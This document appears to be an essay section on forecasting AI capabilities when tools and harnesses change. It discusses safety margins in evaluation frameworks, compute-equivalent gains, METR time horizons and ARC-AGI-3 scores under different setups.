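With a safety margin, a developer acts before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU code, includes such margins. These margins must be large to cover the effects of a harness. Suppose the dangerous level were 50% on Terminal-Bench 4, a command-line benchmark, and a 10-point margin required extra safeguards from 40%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in the Pi harness and 57% in OpenHands, so a developer that tested it only in Pi would not have added the safeguards.

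A margin in points wide enough to cover a jump like GPT-5.4's, from 29 to 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, would flag almost every model. It makes more sense to build the margin into the test conditions by giving the model more tools, time and expert help than the expected attacker would have. If the model still fails, that is evidence that attackers with fewer resources would fail too, at least with the tools tested.

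Testing a model again after release catches abilities that appear when its environment changes. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for continued assessment after a model reaches the market, and METR's example framework specifies events that trigger a new evaluation. Adding a major new tool should be one of these events, even if the model's weights stay the same, because a folder of helper code was enough to raise the number of Brainfuck problems Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64.

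Repeated testing is most useful when the developer can still respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw access when testers find a dangerous ability. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so its tests before release have to allow for tools that do not exist yet.

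## Forecasting capability when the tools also change

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to estimate what people will do with the model, including with tools nobody has built yet. Forecasters usually start by plotting existing models' benchmark scores against training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), release date or a general capability score. They then fit a curve and extend it to predict a future model's score.

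The curve is normally the S-shaped function σ that Ho and colleagues also used to link capability to benchmark scores. With release date as the input, it is

score = σ(a × date + b).

On this curve, the odds of success grow by the same factor every month. If they double every six months, a score of 2% rises to about 4% in that time, and a score of 33% rises to 50%.

A model's score can rise long after release, when someone writes a better harness, a new tool or a skill, even though its training compute and release date stay fixed. Published scores therefore mix progress in models with progress in tools. Suppose better models double the odds of success each year and better tools double them again. If the success rate starts at 20%, a year later new models would reach 50% with the latest tools, but only 33% with last year's tools. A forecaster who sees only the published scores can't tell how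 much of the growth would continue if tool-building slowed down.

### What a tool is worth in training compute

An early attempt to put tools and training on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
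2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Toolformer, a small model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. They therefore estimated that a model without tools would need more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to match it, which is a gain of more than 20. Training Toolformer to use the tools had added only about 0.1% to its training compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with 7 times its compute, which shows only that the gain there is above 7. Most of the techniques they reviewed, including prompting methods and ways of choosing among several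 answers, had gains above 5.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and calculated each gain at a single model size, although some techniques help larger models more. The third step also assumes efficient training, but GPT-3 was trained on far less text than later research recommends for a model of its size. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times the compute. A gain of 20 on arithmetic is much less useful than 20 times the training compute, which tends to improve performance on nearly every task.

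The benefit of some tools can't be measured in this unit. No amount of training can teach a model today's exchange rate, so C′ does not exist for a currency lookup. Other tools become less useful over time, as a calculator does once models have learned to multiply reliably. Later forecasts can use a more convenient unit, the number of months of model progress that would match the gain from better tools and prompts.

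### Weakly and strongly elicited agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predict a general score, then convert it into a benchmark score. The general score is either the common factor behind many benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

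To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues fitted each one to older models from a set of 38 and predicted the scores of newer ones. When they started from release date, the typical error was 8.2 points out of 100 if they predicted through the common factor, 9.5 through Elo and 12.5 without a general score in between. So a general score improves forecasts, at least over short periods, though some of these tests looked only two months ahead. They used Elo for the real forecasts because almost every leading model had a public rating.

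They then drew two trend lines. The weakly elicited line used only scores from their own simple harness, which had a command line, Python and a file editor. The strongly elicited line also included the best scores on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Forecast | Weakly elicited | Strongly elicited |
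|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

In these forecasts, better elicitation raises scores as much as 22 months of model progress on SWE-bench Verified and six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench figure is smaller because fewer people had tried to raise scores on that benchmark. These figures therefore partly reflect how much work people have put into each benchmark.

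The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Sharma and colleagues compared six agents, including leading models of early 2026, and the highest published score was 79.6%. The forecast may have been too high because its curve assumes a perfect score is attainable, and faulty tasks can make the true ceiling lower.

Whether the weak forecast of 54% was right depends on what counts as a simple harness. It lies between the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one in a general-purpose harness and one in a harness built for software repair. A fair check would run the models of January 2026 in Pimpale and colleagues' own harness. The forecast also left out the long reasoning that newer models do before they act, as Pimpale and colleagues warned.

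### METR's time horizon

A percentage on one benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly everything in it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, proposed a scale that can keep growing. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

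chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.56 and a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

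The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less. A two-hour horizon means about a 50% success rate averaged across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

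Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The researcher had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. In January, METR (2026) put the average since 2019 at one doubling every 196 days, which is less than a fourfold increase per year.

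The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and included the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The data are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and most times in the new set are also estimates.

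Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more, and a straight line fitted to horizons across all the years hides this difference.

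METR's trend line also reflects changes in the harness. For each model, METR tries harnesses such as ReAct, Claude Code and Codex on a small set of tasks, picks a suitable one, and then runs the model six times on each task in the full test. This gives each model a fair chance, but a longer time horizon may come partly from better software around the model. Rerunning an older model in the newest harness would show how much of the increase comes from the harness.

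Nearly all the tasks in METR's established set come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The November tests added tasks that depend on judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, at "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

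Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The internal time horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Much of this gap is expected, because real work is less clearly specified than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues beyond those four months, even the growth rate on METR's tasks will not apply to office work.

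A general capability score has the same weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

### Two trend lines on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how far the choice of setup can change a forecast. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. Around June, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's models then improved as follows:

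| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary (compaction). With the same weights and no game-specific tools, Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens.

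OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these public games. In July, a forecaster using the standard setup would have placed models far below that score, while one using the adapted setup would have placed them 10 points away from it.

No fixed correction turns one line into the other. If the score is treated as a chance of success, OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's odds by about 4. The same multiplier would have raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to about 87% in the adapted setup. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%, which multiplies its odds by about 42. Differences between the public games and the unpublished ones that ARC Prize used for Astra may explain part of this. Still, a forecaster who relied on the setup's effect on Sol would have badly underestimated its effect on Astra.

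The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but the adapted score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The adapted score is no longer useful for forecasting, because GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no room to improve on its predecessor. The standard score still shows a gain of 7.6 points.

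Even the standard setup has changed. ARC Prize updated its default prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward. This probably helped later models, since memory matters so much on this benchmark, but ARC Prize gives no estimate of the effect.

A forecaster who collects headline figures will mix the two lines without noticing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses the 62.7%. ARC Prize published both and now labels each result with its setup, because the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

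Scores for older models can also change. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The two figures are not strictly comparable if Strands Agents used the public games, which seem to be easier, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. A forecaster who relied only on the official score would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra had an ability no earlier model had. The later result suggests that Opus 5 already had some of that ability but needed a better harness to show it.

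### How forecasters erred

If forecasters overlook gains from tools, their predictions should tend to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most predictions over the previous 18 months were too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, made the largest errors. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

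Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the same date, and models had reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. The worst miss was in mathematics, where the median respondent to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

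Todd attributes his errors to two causes, neither of which involves tools. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like at low scores. The S-shaped curve implies that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. This is some evidence that he had found the right causes, although the later forecasts also covered shorter periods.

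Tools may still have contributed to the forecast errors. Todd lists agent harnesses as one of four drivers of progress, along with initial training, reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of use, but does not separate their effects. Forecasts of mathematics scores and company revenue could be wrong for many reasons. The errors also went in both directions, since the forecast for SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation was too high.

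Separating the effects of the model and the harness would require testing old and new models in both old and new harnesses. Even then, the harness's contribution could depend on the model. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, so no single estimate of the tools' contribution would be right for both models.

### When models build their own tools

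Tools may become less of a problem for forecasters as models learn to find or build what they need. If an agent writes its own tools during a test, its score at release already includes the benefit. The gain is then part of the ordinary trend across models, and people can add less by building tools for the agent later.

GPT-6 Astra's behavior gives some support to this view. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The agents that wrote Brainfuck generators did much the same. In the standard setup, where Astra could not run code, it invented a compact notation for its notes to record the positions of objects and plan its moves.

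But Astra could not build everything it lacked. The harness controls what stays in the context, and Astra's notes only partly made up for the lost reasoning. The adapted setup still raised its best score by 37 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score reached the maximum, so its smaller gain of 30 points is not evidence that it needed less help. Even a model that writes code well needs people to give it access to a laboratory instrument, a company's private records or a licensed program.

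Building tools can also make progress less smooth. Scores on the Brainfuck problems depended heavily on whether an agent could write a working arithmetic library, so a trend fitted to the weaker agents would have done little to predict the jump in scores from agents that could. Tools that one model builds can also raise the scores of others, as Opus 4.6's helper code did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As strong models produce more such code, older and cheaper models, including those whose weights anyone can download, may gain more after release than they do now.

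Evaluators could check whether tools matter less over time by testing each new model twice on the same unfamiliar tasks, once with only a command line and once with the best tools and skills available. If models increasingly supply their own tools, the difference between the two scores should shrink with each generation. The tasks would have to be hard enough to keep both scores well below 100%.
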